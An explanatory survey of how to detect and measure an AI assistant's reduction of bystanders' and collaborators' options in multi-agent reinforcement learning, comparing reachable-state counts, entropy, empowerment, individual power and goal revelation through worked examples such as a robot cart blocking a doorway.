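# Respecting Collaborators' Agency in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning

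## What it means for an agent to reduce a collaborator's options

Many artificial agents learn by trial and error in places they share with people and other agents. Such an agent can do well at its own task and still leave someone nearby able to do less. For example, a delivery robot may always wait in the narrowest part of a corridor, or a scheduling program may book every good meeting room. Researchers study how to notice and measure such losses of agency, and how to train agents that cause fewer of them. Agency here means what a person or an artificial agent can bring about through its own choices, as distinct from how well things turn out for it. A person's options are the outcomes they could reach by acting differently. A collaborator is anyone who shares the environment or the task with the agent, whether or not they agreed to work with it.

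### Learning from reward

Most of the agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to the result of each action, and a learning program adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total over time as large as possible. The result is a policy, a rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as specifying what an agent should want rather than how it should behave. This is convenient, but the training does not protect anything the reward function leaves out.

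The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

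In a multi-agent Markov decision process, several agents act at each step, and their actions together determine what happens next. If two robots head for the same door, whether one gets through depends on what the other does. Each agent's policy is therefore part of the other agents' environment. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traces the model to Boutilier's 1996 work and reserves the name for teams that share one reward. Other researchers also use it when each agent has its own reward, and that wider sense is the useful one here.

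### Three situations

In the simplest case, all the agents on a team receive the same reward, and the learning program looks for the set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the total. The reward does not record who did the work or who could have done something else. If the boxes arrive on time, the score is the same whether two robots split the job or one carries every box while its partner is trapped in a corner. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each agent also influences how the others learn.

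A second line of work studies assistants trained to help a user. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player game in which the human and the robot receive identical payoffs. Only the human knows the reward function, so the robot does better by finding out what the human wants. If the human wants coffee, for example, the robot should learn to fetch it rather than to want coffee itself. These are now called assistance games, and for years they stayed very small. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled one up to house-building in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Its assistant cut the number of blocks a simulated builder placed or removed from about 200 to about 158, while the finished share of the house rose from about 71 to about 80 per cent.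 Human participants in a study also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a repeated version of the game.

An assistant like this could in principle respect its user's agency. If the user cares about keeping options open, that concern belongs in the user's reward, and a perfect assistant would act on it. In practice, someone has to write the reward down, and the one in the building game counts correct and incorrect blocks but leaves out what else the user might have built.

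An assistant can also reduce the options of someone it is not trained to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an assistant that helps a user while such a bystander acts in the same environment. In one of their cases, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise its own work. In another, a nurse's robot gets in a patient's way. This can happen without ill intent, and even when the system has no record that the other person has plans. By contrast, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that acts for several people with differing payoffs and tries to maximise the sum of those payoffs. That sum includes the payoff of a person the robot neglects, but it would not include a bystander's.

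### The cart in the doorway

In an invented example, a robot cart carries tools for its user, Ana, while Ben, a bystander, works nearby and needs the same door. The cart can park in the doorway, beside the door, or well away from it. Its position determines how many outcomes Ana and Ben can reach in the next few minutes.

| Where the cart parks | Ana's reachable outcomes | Ana's bits | Ben's reachable outcomes | Ben's bits |
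|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the doorway | 128 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Beside the door | 16 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Away from the door | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The bit columns are calculated from the counts. A person who can choose among k outcomes with certainty has log2 k bits of options, which is the number of times 1 must be doubled to get k. Suppose that with the cart in the doorway, Ana can reach seven tools and can take or leave each one. She has 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, or 7 bits. Ben, shut in, can only carry on with the piece on his bench or put it down, so he has 1 bit. If only one outcome is possible whatever a person does, the count is 1 and the person has 0 bits.

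The logarithm makes the size of a loss, in bits, depend on the fraction of outcomes a person loses rather than the number. When the cart moves from its distant spot into the doorway, Ben loses 14 of his 16 outcomes, a loss of 3 bits. If Ana lost 14 of her 128, she would lose about 0.17 bits.

The same rule appears in research on empowerment, a more general measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens later. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If the agent picks one way of reaching each of the k outcomes and uses these equally often, the result carries log2 k bits about the choice, and no other way of choosing can make it carry more.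 In a ten-by-ten maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent with five moves has between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment depending on where it starts, equivalent to 11 and 46 reachable squares. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but most end on the same squares as others, and only distinct endings add to empowerment.

Counting like this ignores how much an outcome matters. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the case of a button that cuts the power to a million houses. To press or not to press is a single bit. Ben's 8 outcomes with the cart beside the door may or may not include the one he needs most, and the table cannot show which. (Individual power, a score built on the goals a person could attain, is one attempt to do better.)

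### Reward, harm, options and the feeling of control

People often say that an assistant "hurt" someone without saying how. At least four different things might have happened, and any of them can happen without the others.

Lower reward is the easiest to see because the training program already records it. If the part Ana wants is out of stock, the cart comes back empty and earns nothing for the trip. But Ana is no worse off than she would have been without the cart, and she can still do everything she could do before.

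Harm is about how well off a person is. One established measure, which Yang and colleagues contrast with their own, compares the person's situation when the AI system acts with their situation when it does not. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a self-driving car speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. If the car's objective is to minimize travel time, speeding through the puddle is the best thing it can do. The pedestrian is worse off, but she can still walk almost anywhere she could before.

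Now suppose Ben plans to stay at his bench all afternoon, and the cart parks in the doorway. His options drop from 16 to 2, but one of the two is what he planned to do anyway, so measuring his output wouldn't reveal the loss. He would notice it only if he changed his mind or somebody called him from the next room. The loss still matters because an assistant often doesn't know what a bystander wants, and in those cases its designer can't assume the bystander won't need the door.

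Agency also depends on whose choice decides the outcome. If the cart rolls out of the doorway at random moments, Ben will sometimes reach the corridor, but whether he does depends mostly on the cart. Yang and colleagues make this point against measures based only on whether a state remains reachable. They argue that a state can stay reachable because of what other agents do, while the bystander's own actions have less and less effect on whether it is reached.

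Feeling in control is different from having options. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite tests of cars that swerved left and right to find their place in the lane, which can startle the driver or cause panic on curvy and hilly roads. The driver presumably didn't feel in control, despite being able to take the wheel at any time. Conversely, Ben may feel entirely free in a locked room if he hasn't tried the door. Felt control still matters for its own sake. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites Seligman's idea of learned helplessness, according to which being forced to stay where one's actions seem to have random effects, or none, can damage mental health. Finding out how people feel requires studies with people, not just counts of the outcomes they can reach.

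### When a restriction is systematic

Whether an agent systematically restricts someone depends on its policy over the many situations in which it acts. A cart whose wheel jams in the doorway takes away Ben's options for a minute, but that is bad luck and is little evidence about the cart's policy. A cart that parks in the doorway whenever Ana is at her bench systematically restricts Ben, even on days when he never wanted to leave.

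Yang and colleagues turn this into a checkable condition. They compare the assistant's learned policy with a reference policy, the baseline for measuring the loss. Some actions, relative to the reference, improve what the user can do from then on but leave the bystander at least δ bits worse off in total over what follows. Let η be how much more often the learned policy takes such actions than the reference policy does, summed over the states it visits, with later visits discounted. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. If η × δ is larger than ε, the bystander ends up with less than under the reference policy. To use made-up numbers, if each such parking loses Ben at least 2 bits and η is 5, he loses at least 10 bits, more than he can regain if ε is 6.

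This is little more than arithmetic, since the total falls when the losses exceed the gains. The theorem does not show which reward functions will lead to a large η. Finding out requires training assistants and observing them, as the same researchers did in small simulated worlds. The condition does establish that whether an agent restricts a collaborator depends on the total losses and gains. A doorway that could be blocked therefore does not count as a restriction, and one blocked doorway is not enough by itself.

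Averaging can also hide restrictions. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a side effect may be rare across all uses of a system but frequent in a small subset of them. For example, a policy might leave Ben free to move in 95 rooms out of 100 and trap him in the other five. Whoever works in those five rooms would be restricted every time, but this would barely affect the average over all 100.

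### Why some restriction is ordinary

It can still be acceptable for an agent to reduce someone's options. Two people can't stand in the same spot, and Ben can't pick up a tool that Ana is holding. When the cart parks beside the door rather than far from it, Ben loses 1 bit and Ana gains 2, and most people who share a workshop would probably tolerate that. Sometimes an agent can't do its task without making someone else worse off. If every road to a destination has puddles, as in another of Saisubramanian and colleagues' cases, the car can either splash someone or stay at home.

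A promise deliberately removes some of the promiser's own options. If Ana promises Ben the workbench at three o'clock, she gives up every plan that has her using it then. Ben can now count on the bench being free, which he couldn't do while she might still change her mind. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim was "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Someone who applied it only to their own choices, at every moment, would never promise anything. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists commitments among the key capabilities that cooperation requires. It also lists exclusion and coercion among the possible downsides of the same capabilities, and counting options is not always enough to distinguish a promise from a threat.

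So a fall in someone's options is a reason to look more closely. The cart in the doorway is worth examining because it leaves Ben with almost no options, he never agreed to it, and a policy whose reward depends only on Ana will block the doorway again.

### Where the question came from

One of the three strands of research behind this question is the work on side effects. Amodei and colleagues described a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path, and they considered penalising an agent for changing its environment. But they wrote that designers really want to avoid negative externalities, or harms to others, and that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. Early tests nevertheless used objects. In Leike, Martic and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the side effect to avoid was an irreversible push of a box.

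Research on assistance considers the wishes of a person, though usually only one. The 2020 agenda proposed cooperative AI as a field of its own, combining research on multi-agent systems, game theory and human-machine interaction to study how the ability to cooperate can be used to benefit people. Yang and colleagues borrow from all of this work. They compare against a reference policy, as in the side-effects literature, and take their assistant from assistance games, but they look for harm to a simulated person with goals of their own.

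## Choosing a measure of what a collaborator can do

To find out whether the cart has reduced Ben's options, an evaluator needs one number for what he can do with the cart there and another for what he could do under the reference policy. When every action has a single certain result and every outcome counts the same, the main proposed measures all give log2 k bits, or nearly that, for k outcomes. They differ once actions can fail, other agents act at the same time, or a person controls many things nobody cares about.

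To see the differences, suppose Ben's room has a left door and a right door, with a labelled button for each. He presses one button and leaves by whichever door opens. In the working room, each button opens the door on its label. In the faulty room, the wrong door opens one time in ten. In the random room, the buttons do nothing, and either door is equally likely to open. In the swapped room, each button always opens the other door.

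### Counting the states a person can reach

The simplest measure is a count:

choice(s) = the number of different states reachable from s in exactly T steps

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, an earlier version of their work on bystanders, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) take this measure from Franzmeyer and colleagues and estimate it by simulation. The program starts the simulated person in state s, has them take T random actions, records where they end up, and repeats this many times. The score is the number of different end states. This takes little compute because the program doesn't have to track which actions led to each end state.

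A similar measure is the entropy of the end states, which takes into account how often each one occurs. If end state i has probability p_i, the entropy is minus the sum of p_i × log2 p_i. Suppose Ben takes two random steps in a long corridor, each left or right. He ends up two squares to the left a quarter of the time, two squares to the right a quarter of the time, and back where he started half the time. The count is 3, or 1.58 bits, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Entropy never exceeds log2 of the count, and rare end states affect it less. An end state that occurs once in a thousand runs adds 1 to the count but only about a hundredth of a bit to the entropy.

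Both measures fail in the random room, for the reason Yang and colleagues give against relying on reachability alone. Ben has two reachable states and one bit of end-state entropy, as in the working room, but he cannot influence which door opens.

Counting has a theoretical defence in economics. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for comparing menus by the freedom they offer. The first is that any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose. The second is that a menu of two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those items. The third is that adding the same new item to two menus never changes which of them ranks higher. Pattanaik and Xu showed that anyone who accepts all three axioms has to rank menus by counting the items, a principle they called "naive".

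A hammer alone and a drill alone rank equally, so adding a saw to both makes {hammer, saw} rank equally with {drill, saw}. A saw alone and a file alone also rank equally, so adding a drill to both makes {drill, saw} rank equally with {drill, file}. Therefore {hammer, saw} and {drill, file} rank equally, although they have no items in common. Repeating the step shows that any two menus of the same size rank equally. When the sizes differ, the axiom comparing two items with one implies that the longer menu ranks higher.

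The standard objection concerns near-duplicates. By the axioms, a hammer alone ranks equal to a red screwdriver alone. If we add a blue screwdriver to both menus, they must still rank equal, so a hammer and a blue screwdriver offer Ben as much freedom as two screwdrivers that differ only in the colour of the handle. Hardly anyone would agree. The fault lies in the axiom about adding the same item to both menus, because how much an item adds depends on what is already there. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared counting with a criterion based on the range that the options span, under which a second screwdriver would add little. But that criterion needs a notion of distance between options, and there isn't an obvious one for tools, jobs or meeting rooms.

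In a simulated world, the same problem arises in deciding which states count as different. If the simulator records whether Ben's lamp is on, and he can always switch it, the number of outcomes he can reach doubles, which adds one bit. The extra bit doesn't affect a comparison between two situations if it is present in both. With the cart in the doorway, he drops from 32 outcomes to 4 instead of from 16 to 2, and loses 3 bits either way. The comparison becomes misleading when duplicate outcomes are available in only one of the situations. If the cart shuts Ben in with fourteen lamps that he couldn't otherwise reach, he can set them in 2^14 ways, so his count would rise even though he is trapped.

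A ranking of menus also cannot show whether someone has taken options away. Economists who work on these rankings take the underlying list of options as given, and Ryan (2012) notes in the lecture slides *Freedom* that this means ignoring "negative freedoms", or freedoms from interference. A menu of two tools ranks the same whether the workshop never had more than two or a robot took away the other fourteen.

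### Empowerment and the part a person's actions play

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that handles the random room correctly. Their paper, *Empowerment*, has the same main title as the later review by Salge and colleagues. They started from board games, noting that strategy in Othello improved a great deal when players realised that having more moves available is generally an advantage. But outside board games, the same action may have different results on different occasions, and a count of moves doesn't account for that.

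Their solution was to treat action as communication. In Shannon's information theory, a sender puts a signal into a channel, and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it. Klyubin and his co-authors let a sequence of n actions be the signal sent, and whatever the agent's sensors register n steps later be the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions A, of I(A; S)

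Here S is the later sensor reading, and the mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the reading carries about the actions. It equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the entropy of the reading and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the actions are known. The subtraction removes the variety in the reading that the person's actions don't explain.

In the working room, the result has 1 bit of entropy and Ben's choice of button determines it completely, so his empowerment is 1 bit. In the random room, knowing which button he pressed doesn't help to predict the door, so his empowerment is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the faulty room, the result is wrong one time in ten. This leaves 0.47 bits unexplained and reduces his empowerment to about 0.53 bits, so he loses nearly half of his influence.

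In the original definition of empowerment, an effect counts only if the agent perceives it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of the firing, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The later review, *Empowerment*, says the measure is meant to capture influence that is both reliable and perceptible. Researchers who study assistants often use the state of the simulated world in place of the person's sensors. A button that opens a door in another building then adds to Ben's score, even though he will never see the door.

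The maximum in the formula also matters. Suppose the room has three buttons, two of which open the left door. If Ben presses them at random, he goes left two times in three and I(A; S) is 0.92 bits. If he presses the right-hand button half the time, it is the full 1 bit, which is his empowerment. Finding this best way of acting gets hard in large worlds, so researchers often compute effective empowerment instead. This is the same information under the way the person is assumed to act, without the search for a maximum. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The one with the key has more effective empowerment, because she can also get to the states outside. (Some assistants use a cheaper stand-in, the variance of the person's end states.)

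An assistant that doesn't know a user's policy can't compute their true effective empowerment, so Yang and colleagues assume that the user acts at random. They describe the resulting score as a lower bound on true effective empowerment. It is a lower bound on empowerment, which is a maximum over ways of acting that include random action, but it isn't always a lower bound on effective empowerment. If Ben goes out by the left door every day, his effective empowerment under his own habits is 0 because his choice carries no information, while pressing buttons at random would give him 1 bit. A measure based on a person's actual habits would therefore fail to distinguish a door they don't want to use from one they can't open.

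Assuming that a collaborator acts at random can also underestimate what they can do. Suppose Ben's door has a four-digit code and he knows it. A simulation in which he enters four random digits opens the door once in 10,000 tries on average, so a run of 1,000 tries has about a 90 per cent chance of never opening it. The estimate would then be that he can't leave, even though he can. The count of reachable states has the same defect when a program estimates it from random actions.

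A deeper problem is that an agent's empowerment can increase without the agent gaining any useful ability. The 2005 paper describes an agent that lives in total darkness and evolves to increase its empowerment. If it has eyes but nothing to see, there is pressure to lose them. But if it can produce a flash that its eyes detect, it will keep both abilities, whether or not the flashes are useful. This may not matter much for a theory of how senses and limbs adapt to each other. It matters more for an assistant, which could raise a person's score by giving them ways to produce effects they can detect but have no use for.

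### Individual power and the goals a person could attain

One way to leave out useless influence is to bring in goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do this without asking what a person actually wants. They start from a list of goals the person might have, where a goal is a set of states in which it counts as achieved. For each goal, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they were trying to. That is the goal-attainment capability C:

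- C(s, g) = 1 if goal g already holds in state s
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended and g does not hold
- C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(next state, g) in all other cases

Here γ is a discount factor, so slow success counts for less. The expected value depends on a model of how a person with that goal would behave, including their mistakes, and on what everyone else does. Individual power then combines the capabilities:

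individual power(s) = log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability counts. A person who can choose with certainty among k goals has log2 k bits, whatever ζ is.

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from axioms. Neutrality means that the score depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to. Independence means that a goal equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher. Two more axioms require that adding an unreachable goal leaves the score unchanged and that making any goal more attainable raises it. Together, these axioms force the score to be an increasing function of a sum with one term, f(C), for each goal. If delaying all goals equally must also never reverse a ranking, then f is a power of C, given the preference for reliability described below. The logarithm comes from additivity,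 which requires the scores of separate choices to add. If Ben can choose among 4 tools and, separately, among 8 radio stations, he should have 2 + 3 = 5 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the 32 combinations.

The axioms for C itself narrow the choice of formula less. C must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, must be below 1 until the goal holds, and must depend only on the possible situations one step later. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

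The case for setting ζ above 1 is that it favors reliability, which *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) explains with coins. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin leads to a different pair of outcomes. The first person's capabilities are 1 and 1, and the coin tosser's are four halves. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2, so both people have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the coin tosser's sum falls to 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits, while the first person still has 1 bit. Any ζ above 1 ranks the certain choice higher, which gives an assistant a reason to make outcomes more dependable.

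The same arithmetic applies to Ben's workshop. With the cart beside the door, he could reach 8 outcomes, which is 3 bits. Suppose the cart now keeps moving, so that he achieves each outcome only half the time he tries for it. He can still reach all 8, so counting the reachable outcomes still gives 3 bits, but his individual power at ζ = 2 is log2(8 × (1/2)²), or 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, mainly for its symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes at will, the score is log2 k. If chance picks among the k outcomes whatever the person does, the score with ζ = 2 is exactly minus log2 k, as far below zero as full control is above it. This symmetry requires a starting state in which no goal holds yet. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they require some goal to hold in every state, which keeps the score from falling below zero and so removes the symmetry.

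The preference for reliability is also open to dispute. Under the exact axiom, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose Ben has a 0.3 chance of getting out of the building and a 0.6 chance of finishing his work, and an assistant changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. At ζ = 2 the sum goes up from 0.45 to 0.65, so Ben has gained power, although most people would not want to trade a chance of getting out for a better chance of finishing their work. The measure gives this result partly because it is neutral between goals, so getting out counts for no more than any other goal. Heitzig and Potham mention a way to weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but this requires knowing something about what people want.

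The general weak point is the list of goals. In an appendix, they concede that some goals come in many more variants than others, or are much broader, and that this can distort the score. As in the example of the two screwdrivers, whoever writes the list decides whether "get a screwdriver" is one goal or two. A system that maximises the score and has some influence over the list could also pick goals that are easy to satisfy. They therefore also consider making every possible state a goal, which removes the need for a list but brings back many of the weaknesses of counting states.

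### How many options to offer

Because individual power includes a model of human error, it can fall when a person gets more options. Heitzig and Potham work this out for an assistant that chooses how long a menu to offer. Each of the k items leads to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal. The person picks the intended item with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they almost never make a mistake. All k capabilities equal this probability, so individual power is log2 k + ζ × log2 of the probability. The first term grows with the menu and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, and therefore

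k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 7.39 − 1 = 6.39, and 6 is the best whole number. The table lists the values for four menu lengths and the empowerment each menu offers.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.32 |
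| 100 | 0.07 | −1.05 | 6.64 |

Empowerment keeps growing with the number of items, k, because its formula doesn't account for mistakes. Each item has a distinct result, so empowerment is log2 k bits, the value for someone who never makes a mistake. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore keep adding items. Individual power depends on both reliability and breadth, and for this person it is about the same with 20 options as with 2.

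The number 6 shouldn't be taken as a finding about people. The formula gives fewer than 2 options at β = 1 and about 19 at β = 3, so the best length depends heavily on an estimate of how error-prone the person is. It also grows without limit as ζ gets close to 1. The error model is crude, since it treats every wrong item as equally tempting and gives no benefit to an index or a search box. People can find the book they want in a library of a million volumes because they don't pick from a list of a million titles. The result does establish that a measure that includes human error has a best menu length, while empowerment in this setting has none.

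The same feature gives the robot a reason to ask people to confirm an order. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys the first command, the capability for either of two goals is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If it asks once for confirmation, and starts over when the two answers differ, the capability rises to 0.964. A second request lowers it to 0.958, because the delays and the extra chances to make a mistake outweigh the protection. Heitzig and Potham's robot would therefore ask once, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask.

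### A chain from attained goals to empowerment

Individual power and empowerment are both expressed in bits, but they measure different things, and it isn't obvious how a high value of one relates to the other. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects them through an intermediate quantity called goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. If Ben is equally likely to want any of four things, and an observer can always tell afterwards which one it was, goal revelation is 2 bits. If what happens looks the same whatever he wants, it is 0.

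Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

floor computed from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that the person's actions actually carry ≤ empowerment

The left-hand step follows from imagining an observer who sees which goal came true and guesses that the person wanted it. If people attain their goals with average probability c, the guess is right at least that often. By Fano's inequality, a low error rate implies low remaining uncertainty about the goal. With N equally likely goals, ζ = 1 and no discounting, the lower bound is log2 N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) × log2(N − 1), where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. For four goals, the bound is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits, at c = 0.9. It falls to 0.21 bits at c = 0.5 and to zero at c = 0.25, which anyone would achieve by luck.

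The middle step holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the results can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. The right-hand step holds because empowerment is defined as a maximum over ways of acting. The person's real behaviour is one of these, so it can't carry more information than the best of them.

The chain allows individual power to be larger than empowerment. In the faulty room with ζ = 1, Ben's individual power is log2(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, while his empowerment is 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never below empowerment for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, with the outcomes as the goals and ζ = 1. Only the floor computed from individual power has to be lower, and comparing the raw scores of two measures would be a mistake.

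The theorem assumes that everyone can observe the full state of the world, no two goals can be achieved together, the person keeps one goal throughout, and the episode has a fixed length. A second lower bound covers overlapping goals, and an operator could estimate it from logs of a system in use. The paper is a preprint that shares an author with the work on individual power, and according to its own statement, an AI model, Claude, drafted the text and carried out the derivations. Its two counterexamples, however, are small enough to check by hand.

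### Useless switches and swapped labels

The counterexamples show that the chain of implications doesn't hold in reverse. In the first, a person stands in a hub that has a board with seven switches and is surrounded by four rooms. Every possible goal is to get into a particular room, and the episode lasts three steps. The robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

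With the switches working, the person can flip any of the seven or wait, giving 8 options at each step and 8^3 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The person can't enter any room, so every capability is zero and an observer learns nothing about the goal. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of four rooms at step one, two or three, or never enter one, giving 13 histories and 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person can reach every goal with certainty, and revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, which give 5.30 bits more, and adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

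Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute empowerment over whole histories, which can give higher values than the original definition. The board still scores higher than the open rooms under the original definition, which counts only the final state, and in a plain count of reachable states. On the board, three steps are enough to reach any pattern with up to three switches flipped, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 patterns, or 6 bits. The open rooms give 5 final states, or 2.32 bits.

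How serious this objection is depends on how the designer describes the world. Real environments vary in many ways that don't matter to people. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. The objection is weaker in a gridworld whose state consists of the positions of a person and a few boxes, because far fewer of its details are irrelevant.

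The second counterexample is the swapped room with a small change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take two goals and an interface that delivers the intended one with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails identically for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. They then swap the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted. But both capabilities drop from 0.9 to zero, and the floor drops from 0.53 bits to zero. Similarly, shuffling the keys on someone's keyboard doesn't change how much information passes from their keystrokes to the screen.

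This example assumes that the person keeps acting as before. If Ben uses the swapped room every day, he will soon learn to press the other button and can then achieve both his goals again. His capability is zero on the first morning and 1 by the end of the week. Empowerment is 1 bit throughout, which fairly describes what he could do once he had learned how the buttons work. So the swap is an objection to empowerment as a measure mainly when people have no chance to learn, for instance because the controls keep changing or they get only one try.

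The next table shows the score of each of Ben's four rooms under each measure. The individual power scores use ζ = 2 and no discounting. They assume that Ben trusts the labels and that the only goals are to leave by a particular door, with one goal for each door.

| Room | Reachable states (as bits) | End-state entropy | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
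| Working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty one time in ten | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | minus infinity |

The score is minus infinity because Ben can attain neither goal, which makes it the logarithm of zero. If some goal already held at the start, as Heitzig and Potham require, the score could not fall below 0 bits.

### How often the scores agree

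Counterexamples show what can happen but not how often, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the simulated person had 8 actions and 5 possible outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and each action's probability of leading to each outcome was random. The person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. How the measures ranked the 50 states within each environment is more useful than these averages. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of states and 0 when they agree on half of them. It was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor, which means that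 empowerment and the floor put about four pairs of states in five in the same order. In this simulation, ranking states by the floor is the same as ranking them by individual power with ζ = 1, so 0.58 is also the tau between empowerment and individual power.

The measures agreed less often about which state was best. Empowerment and revelation picked the same one in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. The authors compare this to a coin flip, which slightly understates the agreement, since two unrelated measures choosing among 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time. When the measures picked different states, the choices were usually close. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. But agreement fell as the environments grew, with the tau between empowerment and revelation dropping from 0.86 with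 3 outcomes and 4 actions to 0.70 with 8 outcomes and 12 actions.

These conditions are favorable. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had swapped the labels. According to the paper, adding either problem can eliminate the agreement. Each episode also lasted a single step, so the results don't show how the measures compare when a person has to plan.

### Which measure suits which situation

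Counting reachable states is hard to beat in a small simulated world where actions have predictable results and the state description is carefully chosen. Anyone can check the count, and it doesn't require a list of goals or a model of the human mind. End-state entropy is a better choice when the count comes from random sampling and includes states reached only by luck. Neither measure is reliable when other agents move at random or carry the person around, as they do in many of the settings where an assistant might get in a bystander's way.

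Empowerment handles noise and other agents without needing a list of goals, which is an advantage with bystanders. It works best as a warning sign when it is low. By the chain of bounds, if a person's empowerment is zero, then someone with four mutually exclusive and equally likely goals can attain them at most a quarter of the time on average, whatever the goals are. A high value doesn't guarantee that a person can attain their goals, because all the bits may come from the switches. In larger worlds, effective empowerment is the version that is practical to compute. Anyone reporting it should state how the person was assumed to act, because assuming random behaviour changes the result, as in the example of the door with a code.

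Individual power is a suitable measure when there is a defensible list of goals and some evidence about how people behave. Someone judging a meeting-room scheduler can list the meetings a team might need and check how reliably the team could get each one. Individual power is the only one of these measures that accounts for human mistakes, delays and misleading controls. It is also the easiest to get wrong without noticing, because a poor list of goals or an optimistic model of the user produces a number that looks just as exact as a good one. An easy precaution is to try several lists and several values of β and check whether the ranking of two assistants stays the same.

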